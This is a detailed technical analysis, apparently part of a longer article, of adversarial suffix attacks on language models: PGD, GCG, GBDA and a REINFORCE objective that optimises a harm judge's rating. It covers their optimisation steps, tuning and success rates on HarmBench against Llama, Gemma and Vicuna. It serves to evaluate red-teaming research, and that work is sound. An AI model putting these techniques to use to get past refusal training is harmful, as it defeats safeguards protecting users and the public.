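which is the probability that two tokens drawn independently with these weights differ. For (0.7, 0.3) it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. Among $k$ tokens it is highest when all have the same weight, where it equals $1-1/k$.

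The index has a convenient geometry. Let $c$ be the centre of the support, the point that gives equal weight to each of the $k$ tokens with non-zero weight. The squared distance from $p$ to $c$ is $\sum_i p_i^2-1/k$, so a fixed Gini index corresponds to a fixed distance from the centre. Mixtures with the target index $S$ lie on a sphere of radius

$$R=\sqrt{1-S-\tfrac1k}.$$

A mixture that is too spread out lies inside the sphere. To reach the target, the projection moves it straight outwards:

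$$p' = c+\frac{R}{\lVert p-c\rVert}\,(p-c).$$

For a target Gini index of 0.32, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the radius is $\sqrt{0.18}=0.424$. The point (0.7, 0.3) is 0.283 from the centre, so the projection multiplies its offset by 1.5, from (0.2, −0.2) to (0.3, −0.3). The weights become (0.8, 0.2), whose Gini index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The projection leaves tokens with zero weight out of the centre and the offset, so they stay at zero.

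With more than two tokens, the outward move can push a small weight below zero. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have a Gini index of 0.54. With a target of 0.30, the formula gives (0.787, 0.277, −0.064), which is not a valid mixture. PGD then applies the simplex projection again and gets (0.755, 0.245, 0), whose Gini index of 0.37 is closer to the target but still above it. A second entropy projection, now with two tokens, would give (0.816, 0.184) and reach 0.30. Geisler and colleagues accept the gap because repeated passes eventually reach the target. They also tried enforcing the target exactly and found no improvement.

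### The entropy test appears reversed

The entropy projection first checks whether a point needs moving. The printed pseudocode returns the weights unchanged if $R\ge\lVert p-c\rVert$, which means the point lies inside the sphere. In the worked example, $R$ is 0.424 and the distance $\lVert p-c\rVert$ is 0.283, so the pseudocode would leave (0.7, 0.3) at an entropy of 0.42 instead of bringing it to the target of 0.32.

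The printed test does more harm in the opposite case. The weights (0.9, 0.1) have a Gini index of 0.18, well below the target, and lie at a distance of 0.566 from the center. Under the printed test, the projection would pull them in to the sphere, at (0.8, 0.2), and raise the index to 0.32. This would make the mixture more mixed, although the projection is meant to keep mixtures close to real tokens. The test needs to return the point unchanged when the distance is at least $R$.

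Unlike the missing brackets, this comparison appears unchanged in both versions of the PGD paper and in the REINFORCE paper. But the REINFORCE paper also states that the projection keeps $X$ close to a one-hot matrix, which is only possible if the comparison is reversed. The pseudocode probably contains a slip that was carried from one paper to the next, but the printed text alone is not enough to determine which comparison the experiments used.

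Anyone who follows the pseudocode literally will have the same problem. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, a personal blog post about an independent implementation, copies the test as printed. The average entropy in that implementation still fell during the search. If the plotted run used the published code, the gradient steps and the simplex projection alone must have concentrated the weights, because the reversed test can only raise entropy or leave it unchanged. This fits Geisler and colleagues' view that the choice of relaxation contributes most of the gain over GBDA and the entropy projection only a little.

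### How strong the entropy projection should be

A strong entropy projection can stop the search altogether. Suppose a position holds weights (0.8, 0.2), the target Gini index is 0.32, and the loss gradient is lower for token 2 than for token 1 by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step and the simplex projection give (0.75, 0.25). This raises the Gini index to 0.375, so the entropy projection pushes the point back to (0.8, 0.2), cancelling the step exactly, and the same happens in every later pass. Without the entropy projection, the weights would reach (0.45, 0.55) after seven steps and the real token would change.

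With only two tokens, the mixtures that meet the target form two separate pieces, one at each end, and small steps cannot cross the gap between them. Giving some weight to a third token can open a path between them, but replacing a token gradually still means passing through mixtures, which the projection discourages.

PGD deals with this by varying the strength of the projection. The strength and the learning rate rise together at the start, then repeatedly decrease along a cosine curve and jump back up. The projection is therefore weak when the steps are small, so it probably does not cancel them as it does in the example, though Geisler and colleagues do not give this as their reason for varying the strength.

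The projection's strength also depends on the difference between the losses of the relaxed and real prompts. Geisler and colleagues conjecture that the projection is unnecessary when the two losses are close. Their wording also includes cases where the relaxed loss is better, which is puzzling because a relaxed loss below the real one is the relaxation gap that the projection is meant to reduce.

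### A prompt of variable length

So far the number of free positions has been fixed. Geisler and colleagues also relax the choice of whether each position exists, by giving position $i$ a number $m_i$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present).

These numbers act on attention, the operation by which each position in a language model gathers information from itself and earlier positions. For a position $i$ that gathers information and a position $j$ that provides it, the model computes a score $a_{ij}$. A softmax then turns the scores into shares. PGD adds a mask to the scores in every layer:

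$$M=\log(mm^{\top}),\qquad M_{ij}=\log m_i+\log m_j.$$

Language models already use a mask of this kind, with entries of minus infinity, to stop a position from looking at later ones. The logarithm turns into a multiplication when the softmax exponentiates the scores, and the factor $m_i$ cancels because it appears in every term for the same position $i$. As long as $m_i$ is above zero, the share that position $j$ receives is

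$$\frac{m_j\,e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{a_{ik}}}.$$

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with equal scores. If both have $m=1$, each gets half of the attention. If the second has $m=0.25$, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and at $m=0$ the first token gets all of it. Because the shares change smoothly with $m$, the loss has a slope with respect to $m$, and gradient descent can shorten or lengthen the prompt the same way it adjusts token weights.

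The projection for the mask $m$ is much simpler than the one for tokens. After each step, PGD clips the values of $m$ to the range $[0, 1]$. It also scales the entropy projection by $m$, so that absent positions do not affect it. Like a mixture of tokens, a half-present token cannot occur in text, so the mask can add to the relaxation gap.

The mask requires changes to each model's attention code. To avoid them, Geisler and colleagues kept the prompt length fixed in the REINFORCE experiments, so those experiments tested PGD without the mask.

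### From weights back to text

The tokens that discretization picks can differ from those the model receives when a user sends the same text, because the tokenizer splits the text from scratch. For example, if the tokens with the most weight at two neighbouring positions are "sun" and "flower", the text reads "sunflower", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. The model then processes a different sequence, and the loss changes.

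PGD therefore decodes the chosen tokens into text, encodes the text again, and computes the loss on the resulting tokens. GCG has hundreds of candidates per step, so it can discard those that change when decoded and re-encoded, as long as some remain unchanged. PGD has only one discrete prompt per pass, so it scores the re-encoded version even if the tokens have changed.

Re-encoding can make a good prompt less effective, and the gradient doesn't account for this because the relaxed prompt never passes through the tokenizer. But without re-encoding, the attack could store a token sequence that the tokenizer wouldn't produce from any text, and the recorded loss wouldn't apply when someone typed the prompt.

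### Adam, restarts and borrowed prompts

The plain step $X\leftarrow X-\alpha G$ appears only in the pseudocode. In the experiments, Geisler and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps a running average $\hat s$ of past gradients and a running average $\hat g$ of their squares. The step becomes

$$X\leftarrow X-\alpha\,\frac{\hat s}{\sqrt{\hat g}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Averaging smooths out slopes that change sign from pass to pass. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat g}$ makes the size of a step depend mostly on how consistent a slope is, not on how steep it is. On the very first pass, $\hat s$ is the gradient itself and $\sqrt{\hat g}$ is its absolute value, so every entry with a non-zero slope moves by almost exactly $\alpha$. In the worked example, tokens 1 and 2 would both rise by 0.1, although their slopes are −3 and −2. This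 first step has the same form as the signed step that PGD takes on images.

One extreme gradient could distort the running averages for many passes. PGD therefore shrinks the gradient at any position where its length exceeds a limit, without changing its direction.

The search can still get stuck. If the best real loss has not improved for 100 passes, PGD abandons the current mixtures. Half of the time, it returns to the best real prompt found so far for the same request and converts it into one-hot vectors. The relaxed and real prompts are then identical, so there is no relaxation gap. As the search moves away from the corners of the simplex again, it may take a different path, because the learning rate and the strength of the entropy projection will usually be at different points in their cycles than before.

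In the other half of cases, PGD restarts the search from a suffix that has worked well for another request. It can do this because it attacks a batch of requests at the same time, each with its own suffix. It picks the new starting suffix at random, with much higher probabilities for suffixes with low losses. Zou and colleagues found that a single suffix optimized on some requests often worked on others, which suggests why this can help.

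Borrowing makes attacks harder to compare. The searches in a batch are no longer independent, so a difficult request can benefit from an easy one, whereas standard GCG runs separately on each request. Relaxation doesn't require borrowing, and GCG could use it too. Part of PGD's performance may therefore come from sharing prompts rather than from searching over mixtures, and a PGD attack on a single request would not get that benefit.

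### No guarantee of a best prompt or a small gap

Gradient descent follows slopes downhill and can end in a place that is merely lower than its surroundings. A theorem about a close relative of PGD shows how little one can prove. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, also optimize relaxed prompts, but they multiply each weight instead of adding to it:

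$$x\leftarrow\frac{x\odot\exp(-\eta\,\nabla F(x))}{z}.$$

Here $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the loss, and $z$ rescales the weights at each position so that they sum to 1. The result is always a valid mixture, so the method needs no separate simplex projection. Biswas and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the method converges to a critical point, where the gradient no longer gives a direction that lowers the loss. This point may not have the lowest possible loss. The proof also requires the gradient to change gradually, which rules out models with certain common components, and it does not cover the version with Adam that they describe for practical use.

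PGD is further from meeting the conditions of such theorems. It uses Adam, changes its learning rate in cycles, and jumps to other prompts when it gets stuck. Proofs for projected gradient methods also usually assume an allowed region without holes, but the entropy projection removes a ball from the middle of the simplex. This can leave separate regions, as in the two-token case. Even if a theorem covered the relaxed loss, it would not cover the loss of the discrete prompt.

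If a mixture has a Gini index of $S$, its heaviest token has a weight of at least $1-S$, so a target of 0.32 guarantees a weight of at least 0.68. This does not guarantee anything about the loss. In the earlier four-token example, the best mixture gave 5/6 of the weight to token 3 and 1/6 to token 4. Its Gini index is 0.28, so an entropy projection with a target of 0.32 would not change it, and the relaxation gap of 0.125 would remain. A real prompt has many positions, and small deviations at each of them can add up to a large change in the loss.

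Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that PGD sometimes takes many passes to find a better real prompt, and the blog post likewise describes the real loss falling in occasional steps. The gap between the relaxed and real losses can therefore waste a lot of computation. But it cannot make a returned prompt look better than it is, because PGD selects prompts by their exact loss after discretization and re-encoding.

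## Timing tests against a fixed target text

The claim that PGD can be ten times as fast as GCG rests on experiments in which every attack tries to raise the probability of the same affirmative target. Geisler and colleagues picked 100 requests at random from Zou and colleagues' set of harmful behaviours and ran PGD, GCG and GBDA on each, using Vicuna 1.3 7B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct. Falcon 7B has had no chat training, so it has no refusals to overcome, and the test on that model only measures how easily a suffix can steer the text.

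Every experiment ran on one A100 processor with 40 GB of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 GB in half precision, and the remaining memory limits how many prompts the processor can handle at once.

To choose PGD's settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the entropy projection, Geisler and colleagues tried 128 random combinations on Vicuna for 1,000 steps, using 50 of the 100 requests. They gave GBDA the same number of trials in a similar range of settings, plus another 128 with an annealing schedule from earlier work. They describe no such search for GCG. The Vicuna results may therefore slightly overstate PGD's performance, because they also used half of the test requests to choose its settings. The Falcon results are less affected, since they did no tuning on those models.

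### Amortized time

A graphics processor works most efficiently on many sequences at once. GCG fills it with candidate suffixes for a single request. PGD produces only one new prompt per request in each pass, so it processes different requests together, 25 at a time in these experiments. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues report amortized time, the running time of the whole batch divided by the number of requests in it.

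Suppose GCG needs ten minutes per request and PGD, running 25 requests in one batch, has an amortized time of one minute per request. GCG takes 250 minutes for all 25 requests and PGD takes 25, so PGD is ten times as fast for the whole set. But someone who needs a suffix for only one of these requests waits ten minutes with GCG and 25 with the PGD batch.

PGD could also run on that request alone. It would then take less than 25 minutes but probably more than one, because much of the processor would be idle. An attacker could also fill the batch with 25 different starting points for the same request, but the published timings don't cover that case. They measure throughput, which matters when testing a model on hundreds of requests, rather than the time needed for a single result. In their later REINFORCE experiments, Geisler and colleagues mention that batching is important for PGD's efficiency.

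### One minute on Vicuna

The clearest numbers in the 2024 paper are for Vicuna after 60 seconds per request. The success rates come from phrase matching, and the last column is the speed multiplied by 60.

| Attack | Success after 60 s | Iterations per second | Iterations in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 | 1,692 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 | 18 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 | 1,758 |

PGD leads GCG by four requests out of 100. Each rate has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The table also has no row for requests without a suffix, although Vicuna complies with some of those.

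The 1,692 iterations and the 18 steps require similar amounts of computation. A PGD iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A GCG step on Vicuna takes 256 forward passes for the candidates, plus one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. Assume that all prompts are equally long and that a backward pass takes as much computation as one or two forward passes (closer to one if the software computes slopes only for the input and not for the model's weights). In units of one forward pass, the minute then comes to:

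- between 5,076 and 6,768 for PGD, which is 1,692 times three or four
- between 4,644 and 4,662 for GCG, which is 18 times 258 or 259.

Because 0.3 is rounded, GCG may have taken between 15 and 21 steps, which would put its total between about 3,900 and 5,400.

This count also shows how to interpret the 28.2 iterations per second. If that were the speed of each request within a batch of 25, the processor would be handling more than 2,000 passes per second for PGD, compared with about 77 for GCG. Such a large difference is very unlikely on the same card. The figure must therefore be amortized over the batch, so one iteration of the full batch takes about 0.9 seconds, and "60 seconds" of PGD corresponds to 25 minutes of running time for the batch.

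PGD and GCG thus keep the processor about equally busy, but GCG uses 99% of its passes to check candidates for 18 token swaps, while PGD spreads its passes over 1,692 small updates.

GCG surprisingly reached 83% after only about 18 steps, which allow about one change per position. The usual 500 steps would take about 28 minutes at this speed and require 128,000 candidate evaluations. If such a short search reaches 83%, then getting past the phrase list on Vicuna is easy, and the test leaves little room for a stronger attack to show an advantage.

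PGD's iterations took only about 4% longer than GBDA's, so the two methods completed nearly the same number in a minute. Sorting the vocabulary and applying two projections therefore adds almost nothing to the running time, and the difference between 87% and 40% must come from how much each iteration achieves.

### What the tenfold figure compares

Geisler and colleagues presented the method as a poster at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. In their abstract, they call PGD "up to one order of magnitude faster" at achieving the same attack results. The speedup is in the time each attack needs to reach the same target probability, not in the success rates after 60 seconds.

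Suppose one attack reaches a target probability of 0.5 after 20 seconds and another reaches it after 200. The first is ten times as fast at that level, but it could be only three times as fast at 0.9, and at 0.99 the second might be faster. The speed-up therefore depends on the probability at which one compares the attacks, and "up to" refers to the largest ratio that Geisler and colleagues found. The success rates on Vicuna compare the attacks at a fixed time, and a four-point gap there doesn't translate into any particular speed-up.

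PGD completes 94 iterations in the time GCG takes for one step, but the speed-up also depends on how much progress each iteration makes. To match the progress of one GCG step, PGD would need about nine iterations if it were ten times as fast on Vicuna, and 94 if the two were equally fast.

The paper's first figure shows the median target probability on Falcon 7B Instruct. A median can hide many failures, because if 51 of the 100 requests reach a probability of 0.9, the median is at least 0.9 whatever happens to the other 49. The March 2025 revision also plots mean cross-entropy, which the difficult requests do affect.

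### Newer models and a harmless task

In that revision, Geisler and colleagues extended the timing tests to Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. Batches held between 15 and 50 requests, depending on the model, so the actual running time represented by each amortized second also varied. They again measured the likelihood of the affirmative target and plotted it over running times of up to about 1,000 seconds. The test is more relevant on these models than on Vicuna and Falcon because the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma put more work into refusals.

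The revision also adds a task that involves no harmful content. A system prompt tells the model to be helpful but forbids it to use a particular word, and the attack tries to make the model use it. There are 100 versions, each forbidding the name of a different fruit, from acerola to ziziphus. Success is easier to recognize than in a jailbreak, because it only requires checking whether the reply contains the word.

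On this obedience task, PGD matched GBDA's result 26 times faster. If the two methods run at about the same speed per iteration, as they did on Vicuna, GBDA needed roughly 27 times as many iterations. This supports the view that PGD handles mixtures much better than GBDA. It doesn't test the tenfold claim, which is about GCG, and the two factors shouldn't be compared. An instruction forbidding a fruit is also a much weaker barrier than safety training, because it is only a sentence in the prompt.

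### Which part of PGD helps

PGD differs from GBDA in several ways, so Geisler and colleagues switched off two of PGD's components in turn and measured the mean cross-entropy on Vicuna. Lower cross-entropy is better. The second number in the last column is the standard error, which indicates how much the mean would typically vary with a different sample of requests.

| Variable length | Entropy projection | Mean cross-entropy |
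|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| On | Off | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| On | On | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

The means fall in the expected order, but the differences are small compared with their standard errors. Adding the entropy projection lowers the mean by 0.007, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.013 if the two rows are independent. Even the difference between the first and last rows, 0.014, is smaller than its standard error of 0.017.

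If all rows used the same requests, a request-by-request comparison could be more precise than this calculation, but the paper doesn't report one. The table also has no row with the entropy projection on and the variable length off, so it doesn't show whether the projection helps at a fixed length.

Removing both components does not lower the typical target probability by much, though the size of the drop depends on whether the cross-entropy is summed or averaged over the target's tokens. If the cross-entropy is summed, as in the paper's formula, the probability falls from 92.5% to 91.2%. If it is averaged and the target has 20 tokens, the probability falls from 21% to 16%.

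The abstract attributes PGD's success to careful control of the error from relaxation, and the entropy projection is the component designed to provide that control. The table doesn't establish that it does, since PGD works nearly as well without it. This result fits Geisler and colleagues' view that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the relaxation itself. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation either, because it has no row without restarts and none in which PGD uses a softmax in place of the simplex projection.

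The narrowing from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10 doesn't settle the question either. Geisler and colleagues counted the tokens after both projections, so the count doesn't show how much each projection contributed. For 20 positions, the narrowing cuts the number of possible suffixes from about $10^{96}$ to $10^{20}$, an impressive reduction. But ten equally weighted tokens would still be highly mixed, with a Gini index of 0.9, so having few candidates doesn't guarantee a small relaxation gap.

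### How fast GCG could have been

A speed-up also depends on the speed of the slower method. Because of limited memory, Geisler and colleagues gave GCG 256 candidates per step on Vicuna and only 160 on the Falcon models, whereas Zou and colleagues used 512. It isn't obvious whether this hurt GCG, because a step with fewer candidates takes less time, but the best of 160 candidates is usually worse than the best of 512. Software can process 512 candidates in smaller groups, one after another, so a 40 GB card doesn't rule out the original setting.

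GCG's processing rate is a bigger concern. In the Vicuna test, GCG processed about 77 candidates per second. Mazeika and colleagues' timing, also on an A100, suggests a rate of up to about 213. In their REINFORCE paper, Geisler and colleagues later timed GCG on Llama 3 8B with a newer processor, an 80 GB H100, and it processed nearly 400 candidates per second. A step with 512 candidates took about 1.3 seconds, of which the gradient took only 0.1. This version of GCG reused stored results for the fixed text before the suffix.

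These rates come from different hardware, models and prompts, so they allow only a rough estimate. If GCG had run at 213 candidates per second in the original test, a tenfold speed advantage for PGD would have shrunk to about 3.5-fold. PGD could also become faster if it reused stored results in the same way. A fair comparison would need equally well-optimized code for both attacks.

### Unequal suffix lengths

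The attacks also had different numbers of tokens to optimize. On Llama, PGD had 70 free tokens, while GCG started with a suffix of 20 and kept roughly that length because it only replaces tokens. In the REINFORCE experiments, Geisler and colleagues also gave PGD more free tokens, with 25 before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had 20 after it.

More free tokens can allow a lower loss, because a long suffix can do most of what a short one can and more. They also slow each pass through the model and give the search more to optimize, so it is hard to say how much the extra length helped PGD. Any advantage from length is not due to relaxation, since GCG could also use a longer suffix. Running both attacks at 20 tokens and again at 70 would separate the effect of length from that of relaxation.

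The imbalance may not apply to every model. According to the revised paper, the example suffixes for Gemma 7B started from 20 exclamation marks, as GCG's did. On Vicuna, the variable-length option changed the mean cross-entropy by only 0.007, but this is weak evidence of how 50 additional tokens would affect a model that refuses more consistently.

### A likely target without a harmful answer

An attack can make the affirmative target likely without getting the model to answer the request. The revised paper by Geisler and colleagues includes twelve attacks on Gemma 7B, each with the beginning of the model's reply. In three of them, the reply turns to something harmless in its first lines, such as nonviolent physical activities.

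Most of the twelve suffixes contain fragments of the target's opening words, often inside a garbled instruction to use them. In the three harmless cases, the suffix also contains words that point towards legal or safe alternatives, which may explain the harmless answers. The search favours any text that raises the target's probability, and asking for a harmless version of the answer apparently does so. The twelve are illustrative examples, not a random sample, so three in twelve is not an estimate of how often this happens.

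Phrase matching would miss such cases. The printed parts of the three replies contain none of the refusal phrases listed in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, so each reply would count as a success unless one of the phrases appeared later in it. Some of the 87% on Vicuna and some of GCG's 83% could be such cases.

GCG has the same weakness when it optimizes the same target. In one example from their REINFORCE paper, Geisler and colleagues used GCG to find a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B begin its reply with the affirmative target more than 60% of the time, but the rest of the reply was harmless.

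A fixed target also suits the way PGD uses the processor. Computing the target's loss takes one forward pass, so PGD can check a single new prompt per iteration with little computation. With an objective based on the model's actual replies, PGD must generate text for that prompt in every iteration, whereas GCG can generate replies once per step and use them to score all 512 candidates. When Geisler and colleagues switched to such an objective, the average time per step rose by a factor of 33.3 for PGD and only 9.4 for GCG.

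## Success as scored by a judge

The March 2025 revision of the PGD paper still claims that PGD matches GCG's strength in as little as a tenth of the time, but adds that GCG was "slightly superior in some cases" under stricter measures of success, such as the HarmBench judge. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the two searches may tend to find suffixes with different properties, even though both minimize the same loss. Their REINFORCE paper reports the success rates of both attacks under that judge, and replaces the affirmative target with an objective based on the judge's ratings.

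### Both attacks on HarmBench

Geisler and colleagues ran the attack once for each of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. The model then generated a reply of up to 512 tokens, always using the most likely next token, and the benchmark's Llama 2 13B judge classified whether the reply carried out the request. The judge's input contains the request without the suffix, so the suffix cannot influence the judge directly.

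GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step and a 20-token suffix. PGD ran for 5,000 steps and had 50 free tokens, half of them before the request. Both attacks optimized the probability of the same affirmative target. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference between the two success rates.

| Model | GCG | PGD | PGD minus GCG | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
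| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% | −1 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% | −9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% | −15 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% | +22 | 4.9 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% | +1 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 54.6% | 54.2% | −0.4 | |

The two means are almost equal, but only because opposite results on the two Llama models cancel out. "Slightly superior in some cases" is an odd summary, because GCG succeeded almost twice as often as PGD on Llama 2 and PGD had an even larger lead on Llama 3.

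A success rate $p$ measured on 200 requests has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points when $p$ is near 50%. The table combines the errors of the two attacks as if they were independent. By that estimate, chance could explain GCG's lead on Gemma 7B, which is just under two standard errors, but not the gaps on Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are 3.5 and 4.5 standard errors. Both attacks were tested on the same requests, which makes the comparison more precise than this estimate implies. But PGD also reuses suffixes within each batch of 17 requests, so one effective suffix can turn several failures into successes, which makes PGD's success rates less certain.

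It is unclear why PGD does worse than GCG on Llama 2 but better on Llama 3. Vicuna 1.5 7B is Llama 2 7B with different chat training, so the two share a vocabulary and architecture. PGD matches GCG on Vicuna, so its weakness on Llama 2 probably has to do with that model's safety training. Yet Llama 3 also has extensive safety training. The 30 extra tokens may account for some of PGD's lead on Llama 3, although PGD still did worse than GCG on Llama 2 with them. Geisler and colleagues also ran PGD with settings they had originally tuned on Vicuna, and did not adjust either attack to individual models.

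PGD needed much less computation for these results. GCG's 500 steps take the equivalent of about 257,000 forward passes. PGD's 5,000 steps take between 15,000 and 20,000, if each step again takes as much computation as three or four forward passes. The true difference is smaller than this factor of 13 to 17, because PGD's prompts are longer and GCG can reuse stored results for the text before the suffix. The comparison also doesn't include GCG's success rate after fewer steps. If GCG had already reached most of its successes after 100 steps, much of the apparent difference would come from running it longer than necessary.

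### Why a likely opening can precede a harmless answer

Neither attack optimizes what the judge measures. The affirmative target is about 20 tokens long, while the judge reads up to 512. The probability of a harmful reply depends on what happens after the opening, and on what the model does when it begins differently:

$$P(\text{harmful})=P(\text{target})\,P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{target})+P(\text{other})\,P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{other}).$$

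Here "target" means that the reply starts with the affirmative target, and "other" means that it starts any other way. The affirmative loss measures only $P(\text{target})$.

Suppose one suffix makes the model start with the target 60% of the time, but only a tenth of those replies are harmful, and all other replies are refusals. The model then gives a harmful reply 6% of the time. A second suffix produces the target only 5% of the time, but 80% of those replies are harmful, as are half of the others. The model then gives a harmful reply 51.5% of the time (4% plus 47.5%). The affirmative loss is much lower for the first suffix, although the second is far more effective.

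Both parts of this example have counterparts in the REINFORCE paper. The Gemma suffix mentioned earlier, which produced the target more than 60% of the time and then a harmless answer, resembles the first suffix. Other replies in the paper are harmful but open with a heading instead of a sentence of agreement. Geisler and colleagues also saw models refuse at first and then provide the answer. A search for the affirmative target does not reward either kind of harmful reply.

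HarmBench also uses the same target for every model. A model may usually start compliant answers differently, and forcing it to use other wording makes the search harder than it needs to be.

Geisler and colleagues describe the affirmative target as inconsistent, a term from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers. A loss is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can return a suffix that doesn't work. The timing tests measured how quickly each attack raised the target's probability, so the fastest attack in those tests could still produce fewer harmful answers than a slower one.

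Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a model is safe. Geisler and colleagues point out that developers are likely to train their models against the affirmative target first, because so many attacks use it. A model could then resist this one opening while other ways of complying remain easy to trigger.

### The REINFORCE objective

The alternative is to optimize the judge's rating directly. Let $R(y)$ be the rating of a reply $y$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The average rating over all the replies that the model might give to a prompt $\tilde{x}$ is

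$$J(\tilde{x})=\sum_y P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,R(y).$$

If the judge's ratings are accurate probabilities of harm, $J$ is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply. A higher $J$ then always means a stronger attack.

The sum covers every possible reply, so no computer can evaluate it. Its gradient has the same problem, but a standard identity helps. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, and therefore

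$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla P(y\mid\tilde{x})=\sum_y P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,R(y)\,\nabla\log P(y\mid\tilde{x}).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the replies the model gives. The attack can estimate it by sampling a few replies, having the judge rate each one, multiplying the gradient of each reply's log-probability by its rating, and averaging the results. The judge only has to supply a number, so the attack needs no gradient through it. Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE, a way to train systems by trial and error. Training adjusts the system that makes the choices, whereas the attack keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the prompt.

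The raw estimate is very noisy. If only one reply in a hundred is harmful, 99 of 100 samples have a rating near zero and contribute almost nothing. Subtracting a baseline from each rating reduces the noise. A baseline that doesn't depend on the reply leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all replies always sum to 1, so

$$\sum_y P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,\nabla\log P(y\mid\tilde{x})=\sum_y\nabla P(y\mid\tilde{x})=\nabla 1=0.$$

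Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each reply with the average rating of the others. With $K$ replies, the estimate is

$$\nabla J\approx\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)\Big)\nabla\log P(y_i\mid\tilde{x}).$$

(They leave out the factor $1/K$, which changes only the length of the gradient.)

For example, three replies with ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 have baselines of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.55. Their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The search makes the harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely, and it moves away fastest from the least harmful one.

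These weights always sum to zero, so when all the ratings are equal, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. This can happen at the start of an attack, when the model may refuse every time. Geisler and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary reply with a rating of 0.1 to each baseline. With three refusals rated 0, each weight becomes −0.033, and the search moves away from all of them. With three fully harmful replies, each weight is 0.3, and the search reinforces all of them.

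The final loss is the weighted sum of the replies' cross-entropies. GCG and PGD already minimize a cross-entropy, so either attack can use the new objective without changing its search method. If the only reply is the affirmative target, with a weight of 1, the loss is the same as the original.

### Four chosen replies

Taking all replies at random from the model would require many samples, especially early on. The attack instead uses at most four, three of which it chooses deliberately:

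- the affirmative target, which the model extends to as many as 128 tokens
- the model's most likely reply
- one random reply
- the best harmful reply found so far in the search, once there is one.

Using chosen replies makes the attack practical but weakens its theoretical basis. The gradient formula assumes random replies, so the estimate is biased, and Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is not strictly consistent either. The affirmative target also remains part of the objective. Its original wording gets a rating of at least 0.5 whatever the judge's verdict, and the first token of each reply counts five times as much as the 128th, so the search still puts extra emphasis on how replies begin.

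An example attack on Llama 3 shows how the four replies work together. At step 7 of a GCG search, the random reply happened to be harmful, and the attack kept it as a new target. By step 17, the model's most likely reply was also harmful. The fixed affirmative target helped the search get started and became more likely until about step 17, but then it became less likely while the harmful replies persisted.

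Geisler and colleagues tested which replies matter by adding them one at a time to GCG on Llama 3. With the affirmative target alone, 35% of the attacks succeeded. The rate barely changed after they added the random reply (36%) and extended the target (34%). It rose to 56% with the stored harmful reply, and to 73% with the most likely reply. They report using 50 requests for such tests, which fits the three middle rates and gives them standard errors of about seven points. The first and last rates can't come from 50 requests, where every rate is a multiple of 2%, and they match the results on all 200. The total improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

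### Success rates with the new objective

Geisler and colleagues then repeated the benchmark with the new objective. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the same attack with the affirmative target.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Gain for GCG | Gain for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 88% | 82% | +31 | +26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87% | 84% | +24 | +30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 22% | +24 | +5 |
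| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 69% | +38 | +12 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 95% | 94% | +9 | +7 |
| Mean | 79.8% | 70.2% | +25.2 | +16.0 |

All ten success rates rose when the new objective replaced the affirmative target. The mean rose by 25 points for GCG and 16 for PGD, whereas switching from GCG to PGD under the affirmative target had changed it by less than half a point. On four of the five models, PGD with the new objective beat GCG with the affirmative target by 8 to 34 points.

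With the new objective, GCG leads on every model, but outside Llama 2 its lead is between one and six points, and none of these gaps reaches two standard errors. On Llama 3, PGD led GCG by 22 points with the affirmative target and now trails it by four. A large lead under one objective is therefore weak evidence about which search is stronger under another.

Llama 2 is the exception. PGD gained only five points, which could be chance, and even GCG with the old target did better than PGD with the new one. This may be because the new objective depends on harmful replies turning up during the search. If PGD rarely finds any on Llama 2, it can reinforce only the affirmative target. Geisler and colleagues do not explain the result, and they did not try other settings for PGD on this model.

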